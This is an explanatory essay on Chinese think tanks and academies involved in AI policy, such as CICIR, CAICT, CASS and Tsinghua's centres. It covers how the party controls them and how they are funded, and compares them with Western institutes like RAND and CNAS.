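# Chinese think tanks and academies that work on AI policy, and how they differ from Western policy institutes

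## Chinese policy institutes and where they sit in government

A policy institute, or think tank, is an organisation whose main work is research or advice on public policy. China has well over a thousand. Most belong to the Chinese Communist Party or to the government it directs (together, the party-state), and a number of them now work on artificial intelligence. They write papers for officials, advise on technical standards, test AI models, publish risk assessments and meet foreign experts. A foreign reader of a Chinese paper on AI risk needs to know what kind of body wrote it, and the body's English name is little guide to this. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations is part of an intelligence ministry, for example, while the Institute for AI International Governance is part of a university.

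### The party, the government and AI

The party makes policy and the government carries it out, though the same officials often hold posts in both. The Politburo Standing Committee, the small group of party leaders headed by Xi Jinping, is at the top. Party commissions set policy in particular fields, and the State Council, China's cabinet, runs the ministries through a premier and several vice premiers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* maps this arrangement for AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, data and algorithms, and companies must clear generative AI services with it. A party body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, oversees the CAC, whose director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial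 policy and technical standards. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China in international talks on AI, and the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency, handles state-security risks.

Asia Society found that many Chinese bodies have a claim to assess what the most capable AI models might do, but that no single evaluator has authority over the subject. It found much the same in Washington. In China, this fragmentation helps explain why the institutes matter. The foreign ministry can state broad principles on AI but lacks the technical capacity to assess a particular model, so it relies heavily on outside experts and think tanks. The institutes that can assess a model may have no authority to decide what counts as a national-security priority.

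### Three types of institute

*Whispering advice, roaring praises* (Grünberg and Stec, 2024), a report for the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, sorts the institutes into three types by how close they are to these party and government bodies.

Official institutes are units inside party or government bodies and are led by party secretaries with formal bureaucratic rank. These institutes have the most direct effect on policy and the least research freedom, although Grünberg and Stec acknowledge that much frank debate may take place inside them, heard only by elites.

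Semi-official institutes belong to public organisations such as universities or industry associations. They have more say over their research, but the parent organisation supervises them. For instance, Renmin University's party committee can veto activities of the university's Chongyang Institute for Financial Studies, even though most of the institute's funding is private.

Civil institutes have no public parent organization. They must register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs, have the least direct effect on policy, and may struggle to get data.

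The same report puts the number of active institutes at more than 1,900, based on a Chinese directory for 2022 that lists 1,928. I would not rely heavily on this figure, including when comparing countries.

Zhou (2023), in *Think tanks with Chinese characteristics*, cites an American index that recognised 429 Chinese think tanks in its 2012 edition and 1,413 in its 2020 edition. Zhou also cites a Chinese book's figure of more than 5,000 new policy research bodies in 2014 and 2015 alone. These figures cannot all count the same kind of organisation. Xi had called for "new-type think tanks" in 2013, and many existing organisations, some of them commercial, then turned themselves into think tanks.

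The boundaries between the types are also not always clear. Grünberg and Stec class the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences as semi-official, although both answer to the State Council, and point out that their size and academic character give their researchers more freedom than most. The party-state's 2015 rules on think tanks divide them into seven groups, with separate ones for party schools, academies of social sciences and the military, all three of which Zhou treats as semi-official. The MERICS scheme is good enough for AI policy as long as it is read as a measure of distance from the state, not of size or quality.

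### The main institutes in AI policy

Two ministries run foreign affairs institutes. One of them, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), belongs to the Ministry of State Security. *Redesigning state security* (Joske and Jeon, 2025) describes it as a bureau of the ministry that contributes to its intelligence analysis. This description relies on outside research because no official organisation chart of the ministry is public, but CSIS, a Washington institute that translates Chinese policy writing, describes CICIR the same way. A reference entry, *China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations* (2016), lists the United States as a key research area.

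CICIR's journal also publishes outside researchers. After a seminar on the American military action against Venezuela in 2026, it ran six papers. Two came from CICIR researchers and the others from Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the military's National Defense University and the Central Party School.

The China Institute of International Studies (CIIS) is the foreign ministry's in-house institute. Lingua Sinica's *China Institute of International Studies* traces its origins to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Grünberg and Stec report that former ambassadors lead CIIS and that much of its research is not public. Its relevance to AI comes mainly through the ministry it advises.

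The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) works for MIIT and is the most involved with AI as a technology. On the site of GSA, a mobile-industry association, it describes itself as "a specialized think-tank for the government", but also lists work on standards, testing and certification. New America's *China Academy for Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)* (2018) credits it with significant regulatory roles. In February 2026 CAICT expanded its safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for AI models, to cover risks from the most capable systems, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

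CAICT is hard to separate from the ministries. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, looked at who wrote CAICT's 2025 report on AI risk. The four authors came from CAICT, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and an AI industry alliance.

Three larger bodies answer to the State Council. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) is the oldest. One of its scientists, Zeng Yi, runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which opened under the academy in February 2025. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) began as a department of CAS and split off in 1977, according to South-South Galaxy. It has 41 research institutes and resembles a university more than a think tank, so it helps to know which institute a "CASS view" comes from. The Development Research Center (DRC) is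 the State Council's own advisory office for economic and social strategy. AI falls within its remit as an industrial and growth issue.

The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is one of two smaller centres at Tsinghua University in Beijing that share people. It publishes papers on foreign and security policy, such as *External Security Risks for China 2026* (2026). Its founding chair, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister. Since October 2019 CISS has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution in Washington.

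The other centre, the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), works only on AI. Its dean, Xue Lan, also chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, as Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* notes. Fu is I-AIIG's honorary dean, and a deputy director of CISS is its vice dean. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, an American survey of bodies that foreign governments might approach about AI safety, recommended I-AIIG for international cooperation and CAICT for evaluating models.

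Fudan University in Shanghai opened its Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) in July 2025, with support from the city government. The university's president leads it, according to Fudan University's *Fudan Just Launched the Global AI Governance Hub* (2025). The center focuses largely on developing countries. Zong (2026) reported in *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* that a network of AI training and exchange centres, which CGAIG had helped develop with United Nations support, opened in Geneva in July 2026.

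Concordia AI is the more specialized of the two private bodies. It publishes the AI Safety in China newsletter and an annual survey of the field, and it rates models on a risk-monitoring platform whose second version it launched in July 2026. Asia Society considers it the most active unofficial link between Chinese and American safety researchers. The Center for China and Globalization (CCG) is a generalist that does more outreach than research and describes itself as China's largest independent think tank. Grünberg and Stec advise caution about the claim of independence. CCG's founder, Wang Huiyao, sat until 2021 on the council of an association of returned scholars that takes guidance from the United Front Work Department, the party's office for winning over groups outside its ranks. They describe the link only as possible.

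The founding dates and sizes in the table for CIIS, the DRC and CCG come from Grünberg and Stec, those for CAS from Zhou, those for CASS from South-South Galaxy, those for CICIR from the 2016 reference entry, and those for CAICT from GSA. Figures for the university centres come from CISS's staff list and from I-AIIG's and CGAIG's own overviews. The Fudan head count of 13 is the project team for *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026) and includes eight research assistants. A dash means that these sources do not give the figure.

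| Institute | Type | Founded | Parent | Size | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIR | Official | 1965 | Ministry of State Security | – | International security analysis |
| CIIS | Official | 1956 | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | About 200 staff | Advice to the ministry that represents China in AI talks |
| CAICT | Official | 1957 | MIIT | – | Model tests, standards, risk reports |
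| DRC | Official | 1985 | State Council | 7 departments, 11 research institutes | Industrial and development strategy |
| CAS | Semi-official | 1949 | State Council | – | Scientific research; parent of Zeng Yi's safety institute |
| CASS | Semi-official | 1977 | State Council | 41 research institutes, 173 research centres | Social-science research on AI governance |
| CISS | Semi-official | 2018 | Tsinghua University | 17 researchers and fellows, 8 office staff | Security research, talks with Brookings |
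| I-AIIG | Semi-official | 2020 | Tsinghua University | – | Research and forums on international AI governance |
| CGAIG | Semi-official | 2025 | Fudan University | 13 people on its 2026 report | Governance research, work with developing countries |
| Concordia AI | Civil (closest fit) | – | None | – | Safety research, risk monitoring, foreign dialogue |
| CCG | Civil | 2008 | None | – | General outreach to foreign officials and experts |

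Institutes in different rows of the table sometimes work together. In November 2024 fifteen organisations, including CICIR, CAICT, Fudan, a CASS institute and the People's Public Security University, jointly issued the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024). Since February 2025 several institutes have also belonged to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. When two Chinese institutes express the same view on AI, it is therefore worth checking whether it comes from a joint paper.

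### Western institutes for comparison

Four kinds of Western institute are useful for comparison. Endowed non-profits, such as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Brookings, draw part of their income from invested gifts. Contract researchers do studies that government departments commission; the best known, the RAND Corporation, is a private non-profit. University centres include Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The newest kind is the donor-funded group that works only on AI policy, such as Britain's Centre for the Governance of AI and Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Both groups and Concordia AI appear among the contributors to the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that Bengio (2026) chaired. Some institutes do not fit neatly into any of the four kinds. The Center for a New American Security, which published *Red Lines* (2026),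 is a general security institute funded by contributions, and it promises to name every donor on its website each year.

These kinds do not correspond to the Chinese types. RAND depends on government work, but its researchers are not civil servants, whereas the DRC is a unit of the government it advises. Carnegie states in a notice attached to Singer and Munga (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that it takes no institutional position on public policy and that the opinions are its authors' own. Such a notice would look odd on a CIIS publication, because the institute's duties include elaborating Xi Jinping's thought on diplomacy.

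CAICT is the hardest to compare with a Western think tank. The American body whose work is closest to CAICT's model testing is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department that few people would call a think tank. Chinese and Western "think tanks" differ partly because the Chinese label also covers work that Western governments do in their own agencies.

Grünberg and Stec acknowledge that European and American institutes often have financial and ideological ties to political actors, but say they work in a pluralist setting, where a rival can publish the opposite view. They think independent and critical policy research is nearly impossible in China. Zhou, writing from Nanjing University, is more hopeful about Chinese institutes' progress but still considers the lack of a competitive market in ideas their most severe problem.

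### Anquan: safety, security or both

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking AI specialists usually distinguish the two. Safety concerns harm from a system that goes wrong, including a loss of human control over it, while security concerns protection against attackers. Translators from Chinese have to choose one word or use both. Ding used both, translating the title of CAICT's 2025 report as "AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report".

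The title "AI Safety Governance Research Report" would suggest a study of models that misbehave, while "AI Security Governance Research Report" would suggest one about hackers. According to ChinAI, the report covers both subjects. It discusses prompts that get around a model's restrictions, black-market hacking tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, and failures of "value alignment", meaning models whose aims depart from human values. It also covers low-quality AI-generated posts, which it classes as information pollution.

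The word *anquan* appears throughout the party-state. It is in the names of the Ministry of State Security and TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, and in the title of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of risk guidelines. English versions normally translate it as "security" in the committee's name and "safety" in the framework's title.

*Anquan* can also include political control of what a model writes. IAPS describes a TC260 standard for testing the *anquan* of generative AI, which covers bias, privacy violations and political control over content. A Chinese company that reports a high *anquan* score may therefore mean that its chatbot avoids forbidden subjects.

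Fudan's centre uses both "safety" and "security" in a single English document. Yao writes of the "AI Safety Governance Framework" in one chapter and of AI "security risks" in the heading of another. According to the same document, Western countries are playing down AI safety, as shown by Britain and the United States renaming their AI Safety Institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, a change that would be lost if a translator used *anquan* for both words.

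## What rules and appointments show about party control

In January 2015 the general offices of the party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued a directive on how think tanks should develop. The directive, which Stanford's DigiChina project has translated as *Opinions Concerning Strengthening the Construction of New Types of Think Tanks* (2015), defines a think tank as a non-profit research body whose purpose is to serve policymaking by the party and the government. A think tank should also have full-time researchers, stable funding and a charter. An institute that worked mainly for the public, or campaigned to change the government's mind, would not fit the definition.

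The Opinions set out four principles. Grünberg and Stec add a blunt gloss to each in their report for MERICS.

| Principle | What the Opinions ask for | Gloss by Grünberg and Stec |
|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | "Party management of think tanks" and a correct political orientation | Obey the party's leadership |
| Service to central work | Research on what the party and government urgently need | Respond to the party's needs |
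| Scientific spirit | Bold exploration and debate between different policy proposals | Suggest solutions proactively |
| Orderly development | Reform of institutes by type, coordinated from above | Avoid social disruption |

The interpretation of party leadership is fair, because whoever supervises an institute must guarantee that all its activities conform to the party line. The interpretation of orderly development seems too harsh, since that passage is about sorting institutes by type and distributing them sensibly, and doesn't mention disruption. The interpretation of scientific spirit omits the call for equal discussion between rival views.

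A slogan late in the document calls for "research without forbidden zones, and propaganda with discipline". Researchers may study any subject, but the party decides what the public hears about it. One clause enforces this by requiring institutes to get permission before publishing work that party committees or governments commissioned, or work that touches on national security.

In return, the institutes were promised that departments would announce their research needs, buy studies, and compare assessments by different institutes before major reforms.

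### The high-end institutes

The Opinions set a target of 50 to 100 "high-end" think tanks that would advise the central leadership directly. According to Zhou, a party reform group headed by Xi chose the first 25 in 2015, and the total later reached 29. Grünberg and Stec report that these institutes are linked to the party's Central Publicity Department, formerly called the Propaganda Department.

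The figure of 29 is slightly uncertain. The list that Grünberg and Stec reproduce still counts the Chinese Academy of Governance separately, although the academy has merged with the Central Party School. The list also labels a research institute of the state oil company CNPC as a university centre.

CICIR, CIIS, the DRC, CAS and CASS are all on the list of high-end think tanks. CAICT, which tests AI models and writes standards for them, is not. Tsinghua and Fudan each have an institute on the list, but their institutes that work on AI governance are not on it. The list is therefore a poor guide to which institutes matter in AI policy, though it is a better guide to which ones the central leadership expects to hear from across all subjects.

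The high-end status was still in use in 2026. In July, Xi told CAS and the Chinese Academy of Engineering to act as the country's think tanks for science and technology. *加快建设新时代高水平工程科学技术思想库* (People's Daily, 2026), an article on the engineering academy's response, treats this as part of the academy's existing high-end role.

### What a supervising body can do

Renmin University's party committee can veto events at the Chongyang Institute and start party disciplinary proceedings there. Grünberg and Stec think the committee probably has little influence on the institute's daily management or choice of topics.

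Party control of universities has tightened since 2015. A day before the think tank Opinions came out, the leadership announced a directive on ideological work in higher education but did not publish the original, according to a translator's note to DigiChina's *Opinions Concerning Further Strengthening and Improving Propaganda and Ideology Work* (2015). In January 2024 Radio Free Asia reported that universities across China were merging their presidents' offices with their party committees. Every university already had a party committee, but the party had never directly controlled the administrative offices, according to ChinaFile's *What Will Newly Increased Party Control Mean for China's Universities?* (2024). If the report is right, the centres at Tsinghua and Fudan now have less of a buffer between them and the party.

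Civil institutes have no owner, so the state assigns them a supervisor. Nine departments, including the propaganda department and the Ministry of Public Security, set out the system in 2017. According to China Development Brief's *Chinese government issues new policy on think tanks*, the civil affairs authorities register each institute and a second body supervises its work. This second body is the provincial federation of social science associations for private social-science institutes, and the government department responsible for their field for others. The government was already applying this "dual responsibility" to social organisations in general by about 2000, with a nearly identical list of duties, although Grünberg and Stec date it to 2017.

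State media presented the 2017 rules as good news. Chen (2017) wrote in *Social think tanks earn recognition* that the government was now strongly supporting institutes it had once marginalised. CCG's secretary-general, Miao Lu, also welcomed the rules in China Daily's *Guidelines issued to prop up independent think tanks* (2017) and expected them to help such institutes grow faster.

Local rules give a fuller picture of the supervisor's powers. The municipality of Chongqing issued its version in December 2018, as Chongqing Civil Affairs Bureau's *关于促进社会智库健康发展的实施意见* (2018). The supervising body there has a hand in every stage of an institute's life:

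- It vets the institute before registration.
- It oversees the institute's political work, finances, staffing, seminars, foreign contacts and foreign donations.
- It can order a badly run institute to reform, and it helps other departments investigate breaches of the law.
- It organises the liquidation if the institute closes.

An institute in Chongqing must report large forums, major publicity and donations to its supervisor. It needs official approval for foreign exchanges and to open a website or social media account. Before it works with a foreign non-profit that has no registered office covering Chongqing, it must file the activity with the police. A party cell inside the institute gives its opinion on important decisions, large donations and foreign activities. If the institute has too few party members to form a cell, the party can send an instructor.

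The rules for forums mention reporting but not permission. However, a supervisor with this much say over money and staff hardly needs a written veto. It can also withdraw its sponsorship, which can end an institute's registration, according to Grünberg and Stec. Business Standard (2017) reported when the national rules came out that an organisation may not operate as a think tank without registration.

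Think tanks also face softer incentives. CASS has an institute that evaluates other think tanks and keeps a database of them. The application form for the database, Chinese Academy of Social Sciences Evaluation Studies' *AMI智库入库申报书* (2025), opens with a pledge signed by the applicant's head that the applicant has had no major public-opinion or "ideological security" incident since its founding. A think tank that wants to be listed therefore has reason to avoid even one public controversy.

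### Foreign contacts and the rules of 2026

The 2015 Opinions promised simpler approval for foreign exchanges. But according to Grünberg and Stec, well-known scholars at a CCG seminar in October 2023 complained that permission to travel or meet foreigners was getting harder to obtain. The scholars also said that the pressure to repeat official messages made them less persuasive abroad.

LeidenAsiaCentre's *Chinese Governance of International Academic Exchanges* (2022) also found that some rules had tightened, and pointed to less visible controls, such as foreign-affairs discipline and information-security procedures. It warned against reading this as a decision to discourage foreign ties, because the rules often tighten as a side effect of domestic politics, such as the anti-corruption campaign. The reason makes little difference to a scholar waiting for a travel permit, but it matters to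 a foreign institute deciding whether to keep inviting Chinese scholars.

Employees of public institutions, including CASS and the public universities, are subject to a separate set of controls that also covers civil servants and managers of state-owned companies. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Entrenches Asymmetric Closed Door Strategy* traces these controls to the early 2010s, when the party removed senior officials whose spouses and children had emigrated.

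The most relevant measures of 2026 cover more than think tanks. In January the party's Central Committee approved rules on "supervision talks" with the heads of lower-level party organisations. Xinhua published the full text as *中共中央办公厅印发《党委（党组）对下级党组织“一把手”开展监督谈话工作办法》* (2026). Each head must have at least one talk per term, and a prompt extra one if, for example, a superior criticises the organisation by name, its failings attract bad publicity, or the head shows early signs of political or ideological trouble. The rules do not name institutes, but the wording appears to cover a party secretary who runs one under a ministry. Carnegie Endowment's *The Politics of Discipline Will Define China’s 2027 “Campaign” Season* (2026) describes discipline as now central to how the party governs itself.

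In May Xi also called for stronger party leadership over the social sciences and for a Chinese "autonomous knowledge system", according to Xinhua's *习近平就推动哲学社会科学高质量发展作出重要指示* (2026). These instructions apply most directly to CASS.

### Who moves between institutes and government

The Opinions encourage officials and researchers to move between government and research institutes, and senior figures do. Yin Hejun was deputy party secretary of CAS before he became minister of science and technology. Liu He, a former vice premier, had worked at the DRC. Bi Jingquan moved in the other direction, retiring as party secretary of the national market regulator to lead the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, another high-end institute. Former ambassadors run CIIS, and Grünberg and Stec found that Wang Yi, the country's top diplomat, contributed to half of the issues of its journal published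 in 2022.

People also move between American institutes and government. Jason Matheny was the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, then worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and became president of RAND in 2022, changing employers each time. Grünberg and Stec mention Brookings as a similar case, but they see a difference in rank. The head of an official Chinese institute holds a grade in the same hierarchy as other officials, and the party can rotate that person to another post.

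Scientists' promotions are harder to interpret. Wei (2026) reported in *Why leading Chinese scientists are rising to the top in the Communist Party* that the number of people from China's elite research academies on a key party decision-making body doubled within a decade. This could mean that scientists have more influence over the party, or that the party has more control over the academies. Both are probably true to some extent.

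CICIR is the least transparent case, because only outside research places it in the Ministry of State Security. The high-end list in Grünberg and Stec names the ministry behind CIIS but places CICIR only within an unnamed "Party-state organ". Geng Huichang's career is consistent with the outside research, since he headed CICIR before serving as minister of state security from 2007 to 2016.

Together, these points are good evidence that CICIR belongs to the ministry. They are much weaker evidence about whether the ministry controls CICIR's daily work, for example by choosing its topics or clearing its public articles. They also do not show that every CICIR researcher who meets foreigners is an intelligence officer.

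### Unirule and Zhu Hengpeng

The closure of the Unirule Institute of Economics shows how far enforcement can go. Five economics professors founded the institute in 1993 to promote market reform. *A Hundred Think Tanks Bloom in China*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations in 2016, called its studies of the state-run economy some of the most interesting available. In 2019 the authorities forced it to close. Officials had declared it illegal, according to a Guardian report that Grünberg and Stec cite.

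Registration rules let officials shut an institute without disputing its research. Grünberg and Stec doubt that Unirule had much influence on national policy, so by closing it the authorities seem to have removed a public critic more than a rival adviser.

The second case comes from inside a high-end institute. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that the authorities had detained Zhu Hengpeng, deputy director of CASS's Institute of Economics, that spring. Zhu had allegedly criticised Xi's management of the economy in a private group chat. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, so the reason for the detention is less certain than Unirule's closure.

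If the account is right, the think tank rules would not have helped anyone predict what happened, because they cover publications, events and foreign contacts, not private remarks like Zhu's. CASS also had a reputation for allowing open criticism. In 2016 the economist Nie Huihua, whom ECFR quotes, wrote that CASS had criticised major policies such as the Belt and Road infrastructure programme without holding back. A CASS researcher may be able to attack a policy in a seminar but still be at risk for mocking the leader among friends. Neither case concerned AI.

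### Western charters and the Wilson Center

The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned MERICS's report on Chinese think tanks. MERICS printed its own rules at the front of the report. It accepts no money from anyone who seeks to control its findings, it keeps sole editorial control, and the conclusions belong to the authors. No outside body enforces these rules, so readers have to trust MERICS to keep the foundation from influencing the conclusions. Chinese institutes do answer to an outside body, which enforces conformity with the party line.

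Many Chinese officials would not consider party control a defect. The Jamestown Foundation's *Building Think Tanks with Chinese Characteristics* reports a 2014 argument by the Chinese Academy of Governance that American think tanks grew out of two-party politics, lobbying and interest groups, and that close links with government suit China better. Some Chinese policy analysts were much more critical of the new plan, objecting that official institutes would keep their advantages in money and access.

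Western governments can also put pressure on institutes. The clearest recent case is the Wilson Center in Washington, which Congress chartered in 1968 and which housed a well-known institute on relations with China. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the center to cut every function the law did not require. The center's president resigned within weeks, and most of its staff were put on leave.

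The Wilson Center was unusually exposed because it received part of its budget from Congress and the president appoints many of its board members. Carnegie and Brookings have private boards that choose their own presidents, so the same order could not have applied to them. Trump's order was part of a drive to shrink the federal bureaucracy and contained no objection to any particular research. An institute that depends on the state can lose its work overnight in either country, but Wilson Center scholars could take their research to another institute and criticise the president from there, while Unirule's economists had no comparable place to go inside China.

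Western institutes need a Chinese sponsor and approval from the Ministry of Public Security to open an office in China. Grünberg and Stec report that some institutes working on sensitive subjects have suspended their activities there.

### Debate that the rules do not reveal

Rules show what the party can forbid, but they are poor evidence of what researchers tell officials in private. Grünberg and Stec suspect that official institutes have frank internal debates, and they think that hundreds of smaller institutes working on technical or narrow questions operate relatively freely. This could well apply to some work on AI. However, in 2014 the Jamestown Foundation described a three-stage review of research conclusions, which would give superiors several chances to soften an unwelcome finding.

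Some of the disagreement is public. In April 2016 the journal of CICIR, an institute of the intelligence ministry, ran an exchange about how think tanks should work, which ECFR summarises. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University wanted institutes to be a social force independent of the state, with more control over their research. Lin Limin of CICIR replied, in effect, that China already had too many experts and needed a small elite with better access to leaders.

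Dissent on a sensitive subject is harder to interpret. Feng Yujun of Fudan University has consistently criticised Russia's invasion of Ukraine and urged China to keep its distance from Moscow. Grünberg and Stec suggest that such a scholar may be brave, that the authorities may tolerate a few contrary voices because they are useful abroad, or that the authorities may even have arranged the criticism. They consider an article aimed at foreigners more suspect than one published only in Chinese, though neither is proof of what the leadership is debating.

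Published work can also disappear. In 2026 six experts from state-sponsored institutes published recommendations related to China's export controls in the bulletin of CAS. The paper is no longer publicly accessible, according to MERICS's *Outbound investment protections + Expanded export controls + Xi in Pyongyang*, and its lead author has played it down as an academic exercise. It is unclear whether the authors, the journal or someone above them withdrew it.

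The 2015 rule on commissioned research makes Chinese AI policy even harder to study from outside. If a ministry asks an institute for a candid assessment of the danger from Chinese AI models, the institute cannot publish it without permission, so foreigners may never see the most candid Chinese writing on AI risk.

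## What budgets and donors show about dependence

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) had a total income of 4.69 billion yuan in 2025, or about $670 million at seven yuan to the dollar, according to the accounts it published in July 2026 (*中国社会科学院2025年度部门决算*, 2026). The state appropriated 70.9% of that. Another 16.9% was earned income, which the academy's units receive for their professional work. CASS does not name the customers in the notes to its accounts.

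The academy's 50 budget units include a university, a library, a memorial museum and several institutes of history. The accounts combine all 50, so nobody can work out from them what CASS spends on AI.

The budget reports of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) give some indication of what the state expects for its money. The main research fund had 3.46 billion yuan available in 2025, and CASS spent 73% of it. The first achievement CASS lists for this fund is studying and explaining the party's latest theory. A smaller fund for foreign exchanges supports Xi Jinping's diplomacy and the spread of Xi Jinping Thought abroad. CASS spent 75.7 million yuan from it, about 50% more than the year's original budget, by using money left over from earlier years. Chinese scholars complain that permission to travel is hard to get, but CASS seems to have the money for travel.

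Assessors also checked individual grants, including one that gave the academy's institute for Asia-Pacific and global strategy 2.65 million yuan for foreign exchanges. They visited the institute, reviewed its records and awarded 86.83 points out of 100. They credited the institute with 11 conferences, seven reports on trips abroad and 11 briefings for the leadership. They deducted points for loose budgeting, incomplete files and an unfinished publication with Canada's Carleton University. The published evaluation does not address whether the briefings were accurate. Such scoring gives institutes a reason to produce more work and keep their paperwork in order, but no obvious reason to flatter the leadership.

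The spending of institutes inside ministries is harder to determine. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also publishes annual accounts, and its *2025年度外交部部门决算* contains much the same tables. Those tables cover the whole ministry, so spending on CIIS would be combined with spending on embassies unless the ministry listed it separately. CICIR's spending is even harder to determine, and even a budget total for the Ministry of State Security would not show it.

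### The academy and RAND

RAND's finances look similar to the academy's. RAND's *How We're Funded*, updated in October 2026, lists its fiscal 2025 revenue by source. The amounts from American federal agencies add up to $334.2 million, or 71.2% of the total.

| | CASS, 2025 | RAND, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 4.69 billion yuan | $469.7 million |
| From the national government | 3.33 billion yuan (70.9%) | $334.2 million (71.2%) |
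| Next largest source | Earned income, 794 million yuan (16.9%) | Contributions and foundations, $91.4 million (19.5%) |
| Income without the national government | 1.37 billion yuan (29.1%) | $135.5 million (28.8%) |

Neither percentage is exact. CASS's earned income probably includes student fees at its university and payments from ministries and local governments for studies. If governments paid all of that income, their share would be 87.8%. RAND's figure leaves out American state and local governments and a line that combines foreign governments with international NGOs. Adding both raises it to 76.6%. RAND does not look financially independent of government with or without these additions.

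The two institutes differ more in who can stop the money, and in what happens afterwards. Many separate offices buy RAND's research. The Office of the Secretary of War and other national security agencies together provide the largest share, 17% of revenue, and the Army provides 10%. If a general disliked a RAND study and cancelled the Army's contracts, RAND would keep nine-tenths of its income. A president has more power, as the Wilson Center found, and could put pressure on every federal agency at once. RAND would be very vulnerable because it runs four federally sponsored research centres, three for the Pentagon and one for the Department of Homeland Security. But it would survive as a smaller non-profit under its own management.

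The State Council could replace the leaders of CASS or merge the academy with another body without touching its budget. The table doesn't measure this power, so it is misleading in suggesting that CASS could survive a cut just as well.

RAND can also seek other funding. Its more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors include the Gates Foundation, Japan's defence ministry and the British government department for science and technology. Chinese institutes have fewer alternative funders. Hayward (2018) noted in *The Rise of China's New-Type Think Tanks* that corporate and private giving is uncommon in China and that private institutes there struggle to raise funds.

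Independence also depends on freedom to publish. Jane Hayward, a political scientist who had worked at Tsinghua, interviewed Hu Angang, the head of a high-end institute there. Hu proposed judging an institute's independence by whether it chooses its own topics, controls its own research and can publish by itself. His criteria do not include funding. RAND acknowledges that requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its research, so it does not do especially well on choice of topic. According to Hayward, Chinese institutes choose from a government list of more than a hundred commissioned topics and can pursue their own research separately. A CASS economist may therefore have more say over what to study than a RAND analyst, as long as the subject is safe.

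The two systems differ more clearly in their rules on publication. A Chinese institute needs permission to publish commissioned research, and its other work must follow the party line. Some of RAND's defence work is also kept from the public because it is classified, but its public reports don't have to follow the line of the president's party.

### Chinese institutes that live on fees or gifts

Some Chinese state institutes get only a small share of their income from the government budget. The China Academy of Industrial Internet, a state research body, expects an appropriation of 35.8 million yuan in 2026. Excluding money from earlier years, that is 6% of its income, while earned income makes up 90%. Its government share is far lower than RAND's, but that doesn't show it is more independent, because all its income, including what its customers pay, falls under the state's departmental budget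 rules.

CAICT may have similar finances because it does testing and certification, but the breakdown of its income is unclear. The DRC doesn't sell these services, so its finances are probably closer to those of CASS.

A testing body that depends on fees from companies has a reason not to fail their products, which matters when the products are AI models. CAICT also depends on the state, but the backing of a ministry may give it some independence from the industry and make it better able than a private laboratory to displease a large AI company.

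Private gifts do not free an institute from the party either, as the party committee's veto over the privately funded Chongyang Institute shows.

### Who pays American institutes

The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS, publishes a list of its donors by gift size. In the year to September 2025, four donors gave it at least $500,000 each: Amazon, the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, the Pentagon's AI office, and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The Japanese embassy gave between $250,000 and $499,999. Google, Meta, Intel, Lockheed Martin and Taiwan's representative office each gave between $100,000 and $249,999. Microsoft and Nvidia gave somewhat less.

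Many of these donors have a stake in what CNAS concludes about AI and national security, but their interests differ. Nvidia and Intel want to sell chips in China, while the weapons makers benefit when Washington fears a war with China. CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control and takes no institutional positions. Even if it follows these rules strictly, donors can influence which questions it studies by choosing which projects to fund.

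Coefficient Giving also appears on RAND's donor list and has funded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. One of the better arguments for the independence of American institutes is that they have rival funders. The argument is a little weaker than usual in AI policy, because one foundation supports several of the main institutes. A researcher who thinks that foundation worries too much about AI can still seek funding elsewhere, including from AI companies.

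The Quincy Institute, a Washington institute that favours military restraint, runs a public database of think tank funding. Its *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) covers 75 leading American foreign policy institutes, which received more than $25 million from foreign governments and $7 million from Pentagon contractors in 2024. Canada was the largest foreign government donor at $4.4 million, followed by the United Arab Emirates and Japan at $3.1 million each. CNAS received $1.42 million from contractors, second to the Atlantic Council's $2.53 million. These totals are minimums, because about 40% of the institutes disclose no donors.

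The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* reports that 50 institutes received $1.5 billion from the American government over five years, far more than the $110 million they received from foreign governments and the $35 million from contractors. RAND now receives about $334 million a year from federal agencies, so it probably accounts for most of the $1.5 billion. RAND is therefore a poor guide to how other American institutes are funded, even though it offers the clearest comparison with CASS.

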